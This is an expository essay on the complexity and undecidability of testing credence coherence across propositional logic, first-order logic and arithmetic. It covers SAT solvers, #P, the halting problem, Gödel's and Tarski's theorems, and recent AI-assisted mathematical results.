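Researchers learned in October 2026 that satisfiability is easier than most of them had believed. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns sentences made of clauses with at most three letters each, and implies that testing them for satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the satisfying rows of such a sentence in subexponential time, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific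 results* adds that it needs only polynomial memory. Subexponential time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, even 1.01ⁿ, but it can still grow faster than every polynomial, so the result does not settle P versus NP. The result also has no practical use at present. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ letters.

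### Checking credences, computing them and having them

The discussion so far has been about how much computation it takes to check credences that someone already has. A reasoner who wants to be coherent could instead choose a coherent function in advance and compute each credence from it when needed, though how much computation this takes depends on the function.

The fair-coin function is hard to compute exactly because it requires counting the rows where a sentence is true. This is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, since a sentence is unsatisfiable exactly when the count is 0. Such counting problems belong to the class #P, pronounced "sharp P". Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting can be as hard as any problem in #P even when each clause has only two letters, although finding a single satisfying row is easy in that case.

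Valiant also conjectured that no polynomial-size formula-like circuit built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting rows. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the conjecture, which Aaronson describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs rule out one natural kind of shortcut for counting, but a program can do more than add and multiply, so another kind of efficient method may still exist.

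Yet some coherent functions cost almost nothing to compute. Pick one row, such as the row where every letter is false, and give credence 1 to every sentence that is true in it and 0 to every other sentence. This function is coherent because it puts all the weight on a single row. It assigns credence 1 to every tautology, however long, and respects every entailment, so *a reasoner who uses it is logically omniscient about propositional logic*. Evaluating a sentence takes about as long as reading it. (In arithmetic, the counterpart of picking a row is picking the standard model, and no program can evaluate every sentence there.)

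The drawback is dogmatism. The reasoner is certain of Peirce's Law, but if "it will rain" is one of the letters, the reasoner is just as certain that it will not rain. The function does not distinguish logical truths from other certainties, and no later evidence can change any of these certainties, because conditionalizing never moves a credence away from 0 or 1.

Using more rows makes the reasoner less dogmatic. Suppose a program picks 10,000 rows at random, once, and sets its credence in each sentence to the fraction of those rows in which the sentence is true. These credences are exactly coherent, since they come from weights on rows, and for most sentences they are within 0.01 of the fair-coin values. But with 300 letters there are 2³⁰⁰ rows, and a satisfiable sentence may be true in only a few of them. The sample will almost certainly miss those rows, and the sentence will get credence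 0, just as a contradiction does. If the reasoner then learns that the sentence is true, no row in the sample fits the evidence, and the program has to find new rows that do, which is the satisfiability problem again.

A regular function avoids this mistake because it gives positive credence to every satisfiable sentence. If the function is also coherent, it gives credence 0 to every unsatisfiable one. We could then use any program that computes its exact values in polynomial time to decide whether a sentence is satisfiable, by checking whether its credence is 0. Since satisfiability is NP-complete, such a program can exist only if P = NP.

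Regularity without coherence is also easy to achieve, since a reasoner can give every sentence credence 1/2. The difficulty comes from requiring both. The argument depends on exact values, because rounding can hide the difference between 0 and a tiny positive credence. With 300 letters, at least one row must have a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰ or less, so a coherent, regular function has to distinguish some extremely small credences from 0.

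### Are the hard cases rare?

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a reasoner might never meet a sentence that is hard to test. Modern SAT solvers give this objection some force. A typical solver guesses a value for one letter and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause forbidding the combination of guesses responsible, then backtracks. A single contradiction can eliminate an enormous number of rows of the truth table. Solvers regularly handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of letters, and some with millions.

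Solvers have also settled mathematical questions. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour each of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. With one letter for each number, the truth table has more than 10²³⁵⁵ rows. A solver running on 800 processor cores showed in about two days that no such colouring exists. A valid colouring would have been a short certificate, but the proof that there is none took up about 200 terabytes.

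*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, claims that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people would expect from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. These codes depend on cases that are hard by design. For example, a sentence can encode that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give a certain 600-digit number. A solver that quickly found a satisfying row for every such sentence would break widely used encryption.

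Other hard cases are easy for people. Aaronson's example is putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. A person sees immediately that this is impossible, because there are more pigeons than holes. But when the problem is written as a propositional sentence, with a letter for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a standard solver tries one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time for such sentences. These algorithms therefore cannot feasibly detect that someone who is certain of every clause in the sentence is incoherent, even though people can easily see why.

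In experiments on ordinary satisfiability with random three-letter clauses, the hardest problems tend to have a little over four clauses per letter. With far fewer clauses, many rows usually satisfy them all and a solver soon finds one. With far more, the solver runs into contradictions early. In between, it often has to search for a long time to settle the question. Finger and Glauber De Bona reported in 2011 that probabilistic satisfiability behaves similarly. They found that random assignments switch abruptly from mostly coherent to mostly incoherent as the number of clauses grows, and that the running time peaks near the switch.

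Nobody knows how close real people's credences are to this region, and beliefs about the world are not random clauses. The solver results show that a large number of letters does not by itself make coherence unattainable. But a reasoner who relies on a solver usually can't tell in advance whether a problem will take a second or a century, so they need some credence to use while the solver is running.

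### What complexity adds to epistemology

Cherniak used the time that logical checking takes to argue against a common view in the philosophy of mind. On this view, an agent must be rational to have beliefs at all, and a rational agent's beliefs are consistent and include whatever follows from them. If no physical creature could meet this condition even with the whole history of the universe, it cannot be a condition for having beliefs. Cherniak proposed a minimal condition instead, under which an agent must make some of the appropriate inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all. He also argued that quick but fallible rules of thumb can be a sensible choice for an agent whose only correct procedures are too slow.

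Aaronson applies complexity theory to the idea of knowledge, starting from an example of Robert Stalnaker's. Most people who can multiply can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether someone "knows" the factors. Aaronson suggests asking what the person knows how to do. People have an efficient method for the whole infinite family of multiplication problems, but no efficient method is known for factoring numbers in general on ordinary computers.

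Knowing how to compute things efficiently also doesn't lead to omniscience, which usually comes from assuming that people know everything that follows from what they know. In 1965, Alan Cobham started with simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and added rules for building new functions, such as applying one function to the result of another. He showed that the functions one can build this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. An agent that could compute all of these functions would still be unable to factor large numbers if no polynomial-time method exists.

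Aaronson does not think this solves the problem of logical omniscience. One difficulty is that a single question belongs to many families. Deciding whether a large number is composite can be hard for a person, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 knows at once that it is composite. What a person knows therefore depends on which patterns they recognize, as with the pigeons.

Another difficulty is that complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, while any actual question has a fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, a constant that counts as polynomial, so the theory alone cannot explain why someone who knows the rules does not know the best move. Likewise, a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out a quick test for one particular list of credences in 300 letters. Aaronson replies that growth rates have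 usually been a good guide to what is feasible in practice, although why they are is itself a question for philosophers.

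## Why first-order logic has no complete test

A truth table is finite, but first-order logic has no finite table because structures take the place of rows and come in every size. A relation such as "admires" can hold or fail for each ordered pair of people, so there are 2 possible structures with one person, 16 with two, 512 with three and 2¹⁰⁰ with ten.

A program can evaluate a sentence in any one finite structure by trying every object for each "for all" and "there exists". It could search the structures with one object, then two, then three. But some satisfiable sentences are true only in infinite structures, so the search would never find a structure for them. Bezhanishvili and Moss give an example in *Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, using a line of points that starts at 0 and a function f that leads from each point to the next. A shortened version of their sentence is "f never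 leads to 0, and f never leads from two different points to the same point". This is true in the natural numbers if f adds 1. It is false in every finite structure, because f would lead from n points to n different points, so it would reach all of them, including 0. A credence of 0.5 in this sentence is coherent, though someone who checked only finite structures might conclude that the credence had to be 0.

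### Listing the valid sentences

A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a program can check whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The completeness theorem, the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*), states that a first-order sentence has a proof if and only if it is valid, meaning true in every structure. A program can therefore go through all finite strings in order of length, pick out the proofs and print the sentences they prove, and every valid sentence will eventually appear. (Gödel's incompleteness theorem is about arithmetical truth, not validity, so the two theorems do not conflict.) A sentence is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is valid, so a program can list the unsatisfiable sentences too.

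A method that goes back to Thoralf Skolem and Jacques Herbrand can rule out infinitely many structures with a finite calculation. It names each object that the sentence requires to exist, then writes out what the "for all" claims imply about the named objects. These instances contain no quantifiers, so a truth table can test them. If they are satisfiable together, the method adds more names and instances and tests again. An unsatisfiable sentence always fails at some finite stage. For the sentence about the line, the names 0, f(0), f(f(0)) and so on never run out and every finite batch of instances passes, so the method never stops.

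### Why validity is undecidable

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the search for a method of deciding validity the main problem of mathematical logic. In 1936 Church and Turing each proved that no such method exists. Turing's proof used the halting problem, and Bezhanishvili and Moss work through a variation of his proof.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape of squares. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Given any machine M, a program can construct a first-order sentence S(M) that is satisfiable exactly when M, started on a blank tape, never halts.

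The intended objects are the squares of the tape at each moment, arranged in rows with time running upwards. A function "north" leads from each square to the same square one step later, and "east" and "west" lead to its neighbours. Predicates record the symbol in each square, the position of the head and the machine's state. S(M) is one long conjunction with these requirements:

- The squares form a grid with a bottom row.
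- Every square contains exactly one symbol.
- In the bottom row the tape is blank, and the head is at a square called the origin, in the starting state.
- A square that is not under the head has the same symbol in the next row.
- Around the head, the next row is what M's instructions dictate.
- The halting state never occurs.

If M runs forever, the full record of its run is a structure in which S(M) is true. Conversely, suppose S(M) is true in some structure. This structure may contain extra objects, because no first-order sentence can single out one infinite structure. But following "north", "east" and "west" from the origin still gives a record of the run. The bottom row matches the tape at the start, and if one row matches the tape after t steps, the requirements make the next row match it after t + 1. Every row therefore shows M still running, so M never halts.

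If a program could decide satisfiability, we could use it to solve the halting problem by writing S(M) and testing it. No program can solve the halting problem, so satisfiability is undecidable, and so is validity. In *The Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey (2012) make the same connection using implication. For each machine and input, they construct a set of sentences that implies a further sentence exactly when the machine halts. The satisfiable sentences are not even computably enumerable. If a program could list them, we could decide satisfiability by running it alongside a program that lists the unsatisfiable sentences and waiting for a given sentence to appear on one of the lists.

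### Testing credences by refuting patterns

There are 2ᵏ possible patterns of true and false for k sentences. A pattern is satisfiable if some structure produces it. *A finite assignment of credences is coherent exactly when weights on the satisfiable patterns reproduce it*, as with the rows of a truth table. *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) notes that infinitely many structures produce each satisfiable pattern, but a coherence test needs only one of them. If suitable weights exist, we can assign each positive weight to one structure that produces the pattern, and this determines a coherent credence in every sentence of the language. The converse follows by applying the earlier argument about constituents to the conjunctions that describe the patterns.

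Nilsson proposed this test for first-order sentences as well as propositional ones, with the proviso that someone must be able to establish which patterns are consistent. Haddawy and Frisch (2013), in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, object that in first-order logic the method may never get as far as setting up its equations, and then yields no information at all. A program can avoid waiting by allowing every pattern at first and removing patterns as it refutes them:

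1. For each pattern, form the conjunction of the sentences it makes true and the negations of those it makes false.
2. Search for refutations of all 2ᵏ conjunctions, giving each search a little time in turn.
3. Whenever a search succeeds, strike out that pattern.
4. Run the linear program on the patterns that are left. If no weights reproduce the credences, report that the assignment is incoherent and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

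If the credences are rational numbers, this procedure eventually detects every incoherent assignment. By the completeness theorem, each unsatisfiable pattern has a refutation, which the procedure finds in finite time. There are only finitely many patterns, so eventually only satisfiable ones remain. No weights on those can reproduce incoherent credences, so the linear program must fail by then. The procedure never rejects a coherent assignment, because it removes only unsatisfiable patterns, and weights on the satisfiable ones can reproduce any coherent credences.

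No program can confirm every coherent assignment without also confirming some incoherent ones. As in propositional logic, assigning credence 1 to a single sentence is coherent exactly when the sentence is satisfiable. A program that confirmed all and only the coherent assignments could therefore be used to list exactly the satisfiable sentences, which no program can do.

A more cautious credence does not avoid the difficulty. S(M) is never valid, because it is false in any structure with a single object, so a credence of 1/2 in it is coherent if and only if M never halts.

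In propositional logic, a coherent assignment always has a short certificate, and an incoherent one may not. The situation is reversed in first-order logic, where refutations and a Dutch book together provide finite, though perhaps extremely long, evidence of incoherence. Evidence of coherence would have to include structures, and an infinite structure cannot be written out for a program to check.

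### An example with quantifiers

Nilsson's first-order example has three sentences of the forms "something has P", "everything that has P has Q" and "something has Q". For the people in a building, P could mean having a key and Q could mean knowing the door code. The second sentence, "every key-holder knows the code", then counts as true if nobody has a key.

| Someone has a key | Every key-holder knows the code | Someone knows the code | Can this happen? |
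|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes, with one person |
| true | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | yes, with two people |
| true | false | false | yes, with one person |
| false | true | true | yes, with one person |
| false | true | false | yes, with one person |
| false | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | no |

Let the credences be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, in the order of the columns. With all eight patterns available, some set of weights gives these credences, as it would for any three numbers from 0 to 1. The program then tries to refute the second pattern. It names a key-holder, Ann, and writes out three claims: Ann has a key; if Ann has a key, Ann knows the code; Ann does not know the code. No row of a truth table makes all three true, so the program removes the pattern.

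The patterns in which the first two sentences are both true must have a total weight of at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Only one such pattern remains, and the third sentence is also true in it, so a credence of 0.4 in the third sentence is too low. The program therefore reports incoherence without refuting any other pattern. In the Dutch book, the person buys tickets on the first two sentences at 0.8 and 0.7 and sells one on the third at 0.4. These bets would gain 0.9 in the refuted pattern, but they lose at least 0.1 in every other pattern.

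If the third credence is 0.6, the assignment is coherent. The program rules out the three impossible patterns and then searches forever. A second search, for finite structures, would confirm that this assignment is coherent, because each of the five remaining patterns can occur with one or two people. A program that runs both searches side by side can confirm many coherent assignments, but not a credence of 0.5 in the sentence about the infinite line. A programmer could add a proof that the line exists, but by the Church–Turing theorem any program that never confirms an incoherent assignment will fail to confirm some coherent ones.

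Incomplete searches can still be useful. Suppose the person has no credence yet in "someone knows the code" and wants to know what values the other two credences allow. The program can compute the lowest and highest possible values each time it refutes a pattern. These limits start at 0 and 1, and refuting the second pattern raises the lower one to 0.5. Further refutations leave both limits unchanged, since someone without a key may also know the code. The interval can only shrink, so a reasoner can stop at any time with limits that are correct but perhaps too wide. Haddawy and Frisch designed inference rules for probabilities to work this way. They add that, in the first-order case, undecidability prevents anyone from knowing when such a procedure has converged.

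### Languages with a complete test

In *Decidable Reasoning in a First-Order Logic of Limited Conditional Belief*, Schwering and Lakemeyer distinguish two main ways to make first-order reasoning decidable. One is to restrict the inferences, which they do by limiting how many times a reasoner may split a problem into cases, so the reasoner misses some valid conclusions. The other is to restrict the language. Full coherence then remains the standard, but the reasoner can have credences in fewer sentences.

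Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that validity is decidable if the language has only one-place predicates, such as "has a key", and no relations or functions. Two predicates divide people into four kinds, and the truth of a sentence without "equals" depends only on which kinds have members. At least one kind must have a member, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 cases to check, which is why the example about keys was manageable. With ten predicates there are 1,024 kinds and nearly 2¹⁰²⁴ cases. If the language includes "equals", the number of members in each kind can matter too, but only up to a limit that depends on the sentence.

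Validity is also decidable for sentences with relations if each sentence uses at most two variables, which it may reuse, and no function symbols. "If there is someone whom everyone admires, then everyone admires someone" needs only two. Every satisfiable sentence of this kind is true in some finite structure, and the sentence's length limits how large the smallest such structure can be. Saying that a relation is transitive takes three variables, as in "if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z". Nakamura (2026) proves in *The Undecidability of FO3 and the Calculus of Relations* that validity is already undecidable with three variables and a single two-place relation, even without "equals".

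Validity in both decidable languages is still hard to decide. Nakamura reports that the problem is complete for coNEXPTIME in each language. This class is a counterpart of coNP in which certificates can be exponentially long. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

Sentences in the Bernays–Schönfinkel class have no function symbols, and all their quantifiers come at the front, with every "there exists" before every "for all". If such a sentence is true in a structure, it stays true when we keep only the objects that the "there exists" part requires and the objects named by constants in the sentence, because removing objects cannot make the "for all" part false. Every satisfiable sentence in the class is therefore true in some small finite structure, so we can test for satisfiability by checking small structures.

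This does not carry over to credences as directly as the other two cases, because a coherence test must also examine negations. The negation of "there exists x such that for all y" has the form "for all x there exists y", which is outside the class. Skolem showed that a program can convert any first-order sentence into one where every "for all" comes before every "there exists", without changing whether it is satisfiable. Credence 0 in a Bernays–Schönfinkel sentence is coherent exactly when the sentence's negation is satisfiable, so no program can decide coherence for the whole class. The test always finishes if each sentence on the list has only "there exists" or only "for all" at the front, because every pattern then stays inside the class. The three sentences about keys meet this condition.

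A reasoner who knows exactly which objects exist can do without quantifiers. In a club with 100 named members, "everyone has a key" becomes a conjunction of 100 claims, and "someone has a key" becomes a disjunction of 100. The truth-table test then applies, but a two-place relation such as "admires" requires 100² = 10,000 sentence letters, and a three-place relation such as "introduced … to …" requires a million. Sentences also get longer, since three nested quantifiers expand into a million clauses.

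### An unknown but finite number of objects

A reasoner might be sure that there are finitely many objects without knowing any upper limit on their number. Coherence would then require certainty of every sentence that is true in all finite structures. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that truth in all finite structures is undecidable too.

Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, outline the usual proof. It again turns a machine into a sentence, but this sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts, because such a structure corresponds to a complete run that ends in the halting state. Their own proof, which a computer has checked, starts from a puzzle about dominoes with a string on each half. Given a list of dominoes, is there a sequence of them, with repeats allowed, in which the top halves and the bottom halves spell the same string?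 No program can answer this in every case. They also confirm that a single two-place relation is enough for undecidability and that one-place symbols alone are not.

If only finite structures are allowed, a program can confirm every coherent assignment but cannot detect every incoherent one, the reverse of what holds when infinite structures are allowed too. A search through larger and larger finite structures will eventually find all the patterns a coherent assignment needs. But credence 1 in the sentence for a given machine is incoherent exactly when the machine never halts, so a program that detected every incoherent assignment would identify every machine that runs forever, which no program can do. It follows that no proof system can prove all and only the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

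### Does a finite list of bets avoid the problem?

For any finite list of credence assignments, there is a correct table of which ones are coherent, and a program that stores the table can look up each answer. Coherence is therefore technically decidable for that list. Since nobody bets on infinitely many sentences, undecidability may seem to have no bearing on real people.

A correct table exists showing which single-sentence assignments of credence 1 are coherent, up to any given length. But no program can construct the table when given the length, because it would then decide satisfiability for every sentence, and satisfiability is undecidable. A program also cannot calculate, for each n, a number of steps within which the search refutes every unsatisfiable sentence of up to n symbols. If it could, a reasoner could decide satisfiability by running the search for that long and concluding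 that any sentence still unrefuted was satisfiable. For truth tables, the number of steps needed is easy to calculate, though usually too large to carry out.

Even a single credence can be hard to check for coherence. Let M be a machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. S(M) is a finite sentence, and credence 1 in it is coherent exactly when the axioms are consistent. Most mathematicians believe that they are. If so, a program that simply prints "coherent" gives the right answer for this credence, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove that the answer is right from these axioms, which are the ones mathematicians ordinarily use.

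## What can be settled about arithmetical claims

A reasoner who must be certain only of valid sentences can coherently give "2 + 2 = 4" a credence of 0.5. Two stricter standards suit arithmetic better. The *proof standard* requires certainty of everything that follows from Peano arithmetic (PA), and the *truth standard* requires certainty of every arithmetical sentence true in the standard model.

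### Respecting what PA proves

PA has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. First-order sentences about numbers cannot refer to all properties at once, so PA has a separate induction axiom for each property that a formula can express. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can tell whether a sentence is one of them, so it can check any proof that uses them.

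The first-order coherence test needs only one change for arithmetic. The program now rules out a pattern of truth values when it finds a proof from PA that the pattern cannot occur. It still eventually rejects every incoherent assignment.

Coherence still cannot be confirmed in general, again because of the halting problem. Numbers can encode the record of a computation, so for any Turing machine M, the claim "M halts" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If M halts, the sentence can be proved in PA by checking the run step by step. If M never halts, PA does not prove the sentence, because PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and so are all their consequences. Credence 0 in "M halts" is therefore coherent exactly when M never halts.

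### Respecting what is true

Every arithmetical sentence is either true or false in the standard model. The truth standard requires credence 1 in the true sentences, and therefore 0 in the false ones, so only one credence function for purely arithmetical sentences is coherent. A credence of 1/2 in any of them is incoherent, even if no one knows whether the sentence is true.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir used this standard in 1982 in a theory of credences about the empirical world. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain that arithmetic is there to help express scientific hypotheses, and that the uncertainty of interest concerns the empirical symbols added to it. For example, if H(n) means that toss n of a coin lands heads, the credence in H(7) can be anything from 0 to 1.

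Uncertainty about arithmetic still affects some of these empirical credences. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Coherence requires "if Goldbach's conjecture holds, toss 7 lands heads" to have the same credence as H(7) if the conjecture is true, and credence 1 if it is false. A reasoner who cannot settle the conjecture cannot tell which of these credences is coherent.

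Credence 1 in an arithmetical sentence meets the truth standard exactly when the sentence is true, so a complete coherence test would have to determine every arithmetical truth. Conversely, anyone who knew all those truths could check a list of purely arithmetical credences by comparing each one with its sentence's truth value.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

The two standards would coincide if PA proved every arithmetical truth. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that it does not. His first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, covers any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. *Every such theory leaves some arithmetical sentence open, neither proving nor refuting it.*

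For PA, the idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. A program can check whether a given number codes a proof of a given sentence, so an arithmetical formula can express this relation.
2. Let D(x) be the formula "no number codes a PA proof of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x".
3. D(x) has a code number too. Call it d, and let G be the sentence D(d). G is the result of putting d into the formula with code d, so G is true exactly when PA has no proof of G.
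4. If PA proved G, then G would be false. PA proves no false sentences, so it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. The negation of G is false, so PA does not prove that either.

Step 4 relies on the truth of PA's axioms. Gödel and Rosser reached the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

Under the proof standard, a reasoner may give G any credence from 0 to 1. By the completeness theorem, there is a structure where PA's axioms and G are all true, and another where the axioms are true and G is false. Putting weight x on the first and 1 − x on the second gives G credence x and every theorem of PA credence 1. The same argument works for any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. The truth standard allows only credence 1 in G.

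The structure where G is false contains the ordinary numbers and extra objects that can't be reached by counting up from 0. One of these extra objects serves as a code for a proof of G. A reasoner who puts all probability on this structure is certain, for each ordinary number, that it does not code a proof of G, but is also certain that some number does. These beliefs are coherent under the proof standard.

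### Tarski's theorem on truth

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. The proof uses the same construction as Gödel's. If there were such a formula, True(x), we could write a formula U(x) meaning "the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x is not true". Let u be the code of U(x). The sentence U(u) would then be true exactly when it was not true, which is impossible, so True(x) does not exist.

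Arithmetical formulas can define every set that a program can list, and many that no program can list, but no arithmetical formula can define the set of arithmetical truths. So no program can list either the coherent or the incoherent assignments under the truth standard. Under the proof standard, a search can at least find every incoherent assignment.

Tarski's theorem also implies, as Mercier and colleagues show, that no arithmetical formula can define a credence function that meets the truth standard, even through closer and closer approximations. If one did, "the sentence with code x has credence 1" would define arithmetical truth. Gaifman and Snir, aware of this, proposed counting a function as definable if a formula defines its credences in simple empirical sentences such as "toss 7 or toss 8 lands heads", because in their theory these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues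 object that these sentences contain nothing from arithmetic except names for numbers, although arithmetic was included to express more complex hypotheses.

### Levels of arithmetical sentences

Truth is definable for limited classes of arithmetical sentences. Logicians classify these sentences by the "for all" and "there exists" at the front, ignoring any with a limited range, such as "for all x below 100", because a program can check those case by case. A Σ1 sentence starts with "there exists" and a Π1 sentence with "for all", and in both, a finite calculation can check the rest for any given numbers. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all … there exists …", a Σ2 sentence has the reverse order, and each further alternation adds a level. For each level, some arithmetical formula defines truth for the sentences at that level, but by Tarski's theorem, no single arithmetical formula defines truth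 for all levels.

The levels also measure how hard sentences are to settle. An imaginary device that solved the halting problem could settle every Σ1 and Π1 sentence, but not every Π2 sentence.

| Kind of sentence | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| finite calculation | PA proves it | PA refutes it |
| Σ1 | PA proves it | PA may leave it open |
| Π1 | PA may leave it open | PA refutes it |
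| Π2 | PA may leave it open | PA may leave it open |

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence because one example is enough to establish it, and PA can verify the example by calculation. The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1, so PA refutes every false Π1 sentence.

### A finite calculation: 2⁶⁷ − 1

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne included 2⁶⁷ − 1 in a list of prime numbers. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not prime, using a method that did not reveal any factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903:

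2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole reportedly said that finding them had taken three years of Sundays. Checking the multiplication by hand takes minutes.

Both standards require credence 0 in "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime", and they already did in 1644. Mersenne could in principle have settled the question by trying every possible divisor up to the number's square root, about 12 billion, but nobody could have done so by hand.

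### A Π1 claim: Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1 because a program can check any given even number by trying all pairs of smaller primes. A single counterexample would refute it. By 2014 Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but infinitely many cases remain, so checking cases one by one cannot prove the conjecture.

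An arithmetical claim can hold for a long run of numbers and still be false. In 1919 George Pólya considered the claim that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. The claim holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number.

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA refutes it, and both standards require credence 0. If it is true and PA proves it, both require credence 1. The standards differ only if it is true but undecidable in PA, in which case the proof standard allows any credence. A proof that the conjecture is undecidable in PA would also show that it is true, since PA would refute it if it were false.

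According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians using AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November 2026. Goldbach's conjecture appears to have still been open at the end of that period.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, with the company's AI model Claude. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof, about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, had passed several independent checks by the next day.

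The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence about whole numbers, so the truth standard requires credence 1 in that sentence. The proof standard may not require it, because Lean allows principles stronger than PA's axioms, so a proof in Lean does not by itself show that PA proves the sentence. If PA does not prove it, someone who is certain of every axiom of PA can still coherently doubt the sentence under the proof standard.

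### A Π2 claim: the twin prime conjecture

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Its arithmetical form is the Π2 sentence *for every number n there exists a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime*.

No single observation can prove or refute the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every n there is a pair of twin primes larger than n. A pair discovered in 2016 has 388,342 digits in each prime, but this only confirms the claim for smaller values of n. A long stretch of numbers without twin primes would not refute it either, because another pair could come later. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that no pairs exist beyond a certain point, which is a Π1 claim.

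The conjecture was still unproved in September 2026, when Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) described rapid progress on a weaker version. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap of less than 70 million between primes occurs infinitely often. By 2014 other mathematicians had lowered this limit to 246, where it stayed until Julia Stadlmann reduced it to 240 in the summer of 2026. Within days, researchers at the company Axiom Math combined Stadlmann's ideas with an automated theorem prover to reach 212, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached 186. theHigherGeometer (2026) gives the same figures on Mathstodon and notes that Stadlmann did not use AI for her improvement.

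For every n, there are two primes above n that are at most 186 apart. This theorem is a Π2 claim, so a finite proof can settle a Π2 claim even though no collection of examples can. The twin prime conjecture is the same claim with 2 in place of 186.

Unlike with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that PA leaves the twin prime conjecture open would not show whether it is true. Even if there were a last pair of twin primes, PA might be unable to prove that no more exist. If PA does leave the conjecture open, the proof standard allows any credence in it. The truth standard requires a credence of either 0 or 1, but the unprovability result would not show which.

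### The consistency of PA

A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Once proofs are coded as numbers, the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" expresses the consistency of PA. Like Goldbach's conjecture, this sentence is Π1, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The proof builds on the sentence G from the first theorem, which is true if and only if PA does not prove G. If PA proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so prove the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. PA can formalize this argument and prove "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

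Mathematicians have a simple reason to believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. Its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and true sentences never imply a contradiction. Mathematicians can formalize this reasoning in set theory. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof that used a form of induction stronger than PA's.

The truth standard requires credence 1 in PA's consistency, but the proof standard allows any credence, including 0. Under the proof standard, a reasoner can coherently be certain of every axiom of PA and also certain that those axioms lead to a contradiction. Adding PA's consistency as an axiom would rule this out, but the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either. Nor can any other consistent theory that extends PA with axioms a program can list.

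## Why no computable credence function covers arithmetic coherently

In propositional logic, a program can extend any coherent credence assignment to the whole language. In arithmetic, this can fail even when the assignment contains only one credence. Assigning credence 1/2 to a certain true conjunction of seven simple axioms is coherent by the rules of first-order logic, but no program can compute a coherent credence function that gives this conjunction any credence other than 0.

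A credence function counts as computable here if some program, given any sentence and margin of error, returns a fraction within that margin of the sentence's credence.
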